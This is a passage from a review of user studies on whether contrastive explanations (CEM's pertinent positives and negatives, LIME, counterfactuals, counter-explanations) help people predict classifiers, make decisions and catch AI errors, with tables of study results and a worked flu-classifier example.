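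Experts may also disagree with each other. Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Explainers*, interviewed 26 university teachers about LIME and SHAP explanations for neural networks that predicted students' success in online courses. The two methods differed significantly on which features mattered, and the teachers didn't agree on which explanations to trust. The MACEM study had only one expert per field, so its result could depend heavily on who that expert was.

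### Predicting what the classifier will do

Researchers can test people's understanding of a model by asking them to predict its output. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* calls this simulatability and distinguishes it from faithfulness.

The flu classifier shows how a PP and a PN might affect such predictions. There are 16 possible patients if each symptom is either present or absent, and the classifier labels three of them "flu". Suppose a reader sees only the first patient's explanation, "flu because fever is present and sputum is absent", and applies it as a rule to all 16:

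| Reader's rule | Correct predictions out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Always "not flu" | 13 |
| "Flu" if there is a fever (PP only) | 11 |
| "Flu" if there is no sputum (PN only) | 11 |
| "Flu" if there is a fever and no sputum (both) | 15 |

Used alone, the PP and the PN each do worse than always answering "not flu". Used together, they fail only for the patient with fever and chills but no cough. A real classifier would be much harder to predict from one explanation, but this example is a good reason to test PPs and PNs separately and together.

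Luss and Dhurandhar, who also helped develop CEM, tested PPs separately. They trained two digit classifiers, one with 99.9% accuracy and one with 60.2%. Participants saw a digit that the classifiers had labelled differently, along with an explanation from each, and had to work out which classifier had given which label. The 37 participants had backgrounds in quantitative subjects. Each answered ten such questions for CEM's PPs, ten for LIME and ten for PSEM's series of shrinking explanations, then chose the type of explanation they had found most useful.

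| Explanation | Correct answers | Chosen as most useful |
|---|---|---|
| PPs from CEM | 41.1% | 35.1% |
| LIME | 43.5% | 24.3% |
| PSEM | 58.9% | 40.5% |

More people preferred PPs than preferred LIME, but participants did no better with PPs. PSEM's lead over both was statistically significant, although it also gave people more images to work with. Participants could answer "cannot tell", and did so most often for LIME, so the scores below 50% for PPs and LIME don't mean that these methods were worse than guessing. But the scores are no evidence that a single PP helps people tell a good classifier from a bad one.

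*CX-ToM* (2021), by researchers outside the CEM group, compared CEM with their own method. Participants studied 25 photos with a network's answers and one type of explanation, then predicted the network's answers for eight new photos without help. The table shows their scores for "justified trust", a measure of correct predictions. The expert participants had experience training image classifiers.

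| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| LRP | 31.1% | 51.1% |
| LIME | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| CEM | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| CX-ToM | 72.1% | 74.5% |

This is the best evidence that CEM's explanations help people predict a classifier, but the groups were very small, with 12 non-experts or five experts per explanation. Each non-expert saw eight photos, so CEM's lead over LIME in those groups amounts to about five answers out of 96. The study doesn't separate PPs from PNs, so either could be responsible.

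The training may also have favoured some methods. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) argues that the unusual training task in a similar study probably put methods that don't use counterfactuals at a disadvantage in the test. That study evaluated a method called CoCoX, used the same measure and also included CEM. If the training had a similar effect here, it could partly explain CEM's lead over LIME.

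In *CX-ToM*, ratings again did not match performance. The non-experts rated CEM below LIME on all five satisfaction scales, including understandability (2.9 against 4.1 out of 9), but they predicted the network's behavior slightly better with CEM.

### Counterfactuals and people's decisions

Larger studies have examined counterfactuals, the closest relatives of PNs. Their results may not fully apply to PNs, since a counterfactual can remove features as well as add them.

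Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI. One group got no explanation and another got attribution scores. A third got ordinary counterfactuals, each with a single set of changed values, and a fourth got counterfactuals with a range for each value. Röber and colleagues tested three abilities:

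- **Estimating the true price:** People with ranges were significantly more accurate than those with no explanation. Ordinary counterfactuals and attribution scores gave no significant improvement (p = 0.079 and 0.163).
- **Predicting the AI's estimate for a new house:** No type of explanation made a significant difference.
- **Choosing between their own estimate and the AI's:** People with ranges chose the AI more often, but only when they could see all the information about the house.

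Röber and colleagues found a significant difference only between ranges and no explanation. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, yet they conclude that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations. Ordinary counterfactuals may have a small benefit that the study was too small to detect.

A PN could also be a range of values. For the flu patient, it could be the range of sputum levels, from 0.8 to 1, that would change the class. A reader would learn more from this range than from CEM's single value, and it would be easy to calculate for a simple classifier.

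Röber and colleagues' review of earlier studies shows a similar gap between opinion and performance. People consistently find counterfactuals useful and satisfying, but only some experiments show that counterfactuals help them understand the model better. The review also cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method test it on users.

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports better results. In the study, 179 people decided whether to accept or reject four loan applications, two of which the AI had predicted wrongly. They decided once after seeing only the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation from LIME, Anchors or DiCE. Counterfactuals from DiCE raised the number of correct decisions by 0.31 out of four (p = 0.002, a small to medium effect of d = 0.425). Neither LIME nor Anchors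 led to a significant improvement.

Anchors produces rules that are meant to be sufficient for a prediction, so its explanations are closer to PPs, while DiCE's counterfactuals are closer to PNs. The comparison therefore gives some indirect support to explanations that show what would change a decision. But participants were most satisfied with the rules and least satisfied with the counterfactuals, whereas the crowd workers in the CEM-MAF study preferred PNs.

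The study had no group that reconsidered without an explanation, so some of the improvement may come from having a second chance. Participants who used LIME improved by about 0.2, so the advantage of counterfactuals was quite small. The benefit also depended on how accurate people believed the AI was. Participants who read that it was 63% accurate improved by 0.45 with counterfactuals. Those who read that it was 96% accurate improved by only 0.15, which was not significant. They ended with 1.85 correct decisions, fewer than the two they would have made by always following the AI.

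### Learning from the contrast and catching errors

CEM contrasts the prediction with the closest class, but a reader may have another alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* reports an experiment with 628 people in which explanations contrasted the AI's answer with the one a layperson would probably choose. Participants had to pick the best of seven exercises for fictional people. They completed five tasks alone, 14 with an AI that was right 71.4% of the time, and five more alone.

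On the final tasks, people who had seen these contrastive explanations got 47% right, compared with 39% for those whose explanations covered only the AI's choice (d = 0.35) and 32% for those who had worked without AI. People whose explanations used a randomly chosen foil got 41% right. The difference between the likely and random foils was not quite significant (p = 0.09), but it suggests that the choice of foil matters. CEM's closest class might only sometimes be the alternative the reader has in mind.

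The explanations also taught facts about exercise, such as which activities help with weight loss. A PN describes only the classifier, so it might not improve people's skills in the same way. How competent the participants felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

While people were using the AI, contrastive explanations made little difference. Accuracy was 56% with them and 58% with ordinary explanations. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either type. In those cases, the foil may have been even worse than the AI's answer, so the contrast made the wrong answer look good. A PN could have the same effect if the predicted class and the closest class are both wrong.

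Explanations can make people worse at noticing errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, and much of the increase came when its prediction was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed.

Evidence against the AI's answer seems more useful for catching errors. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons to doubt the AI's recommendation. Showing them only when users' trust was high reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of users' final decisions by 8–20%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one task users with high trust did worse than with no counter-explanations.

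PPs and PNs both support the predicted class, so they don't provide evidence against it. If a patient diagnosed with flu also has chills, the explanation leaves out the chills, even though they are the best reason to doubt the diagnosis.
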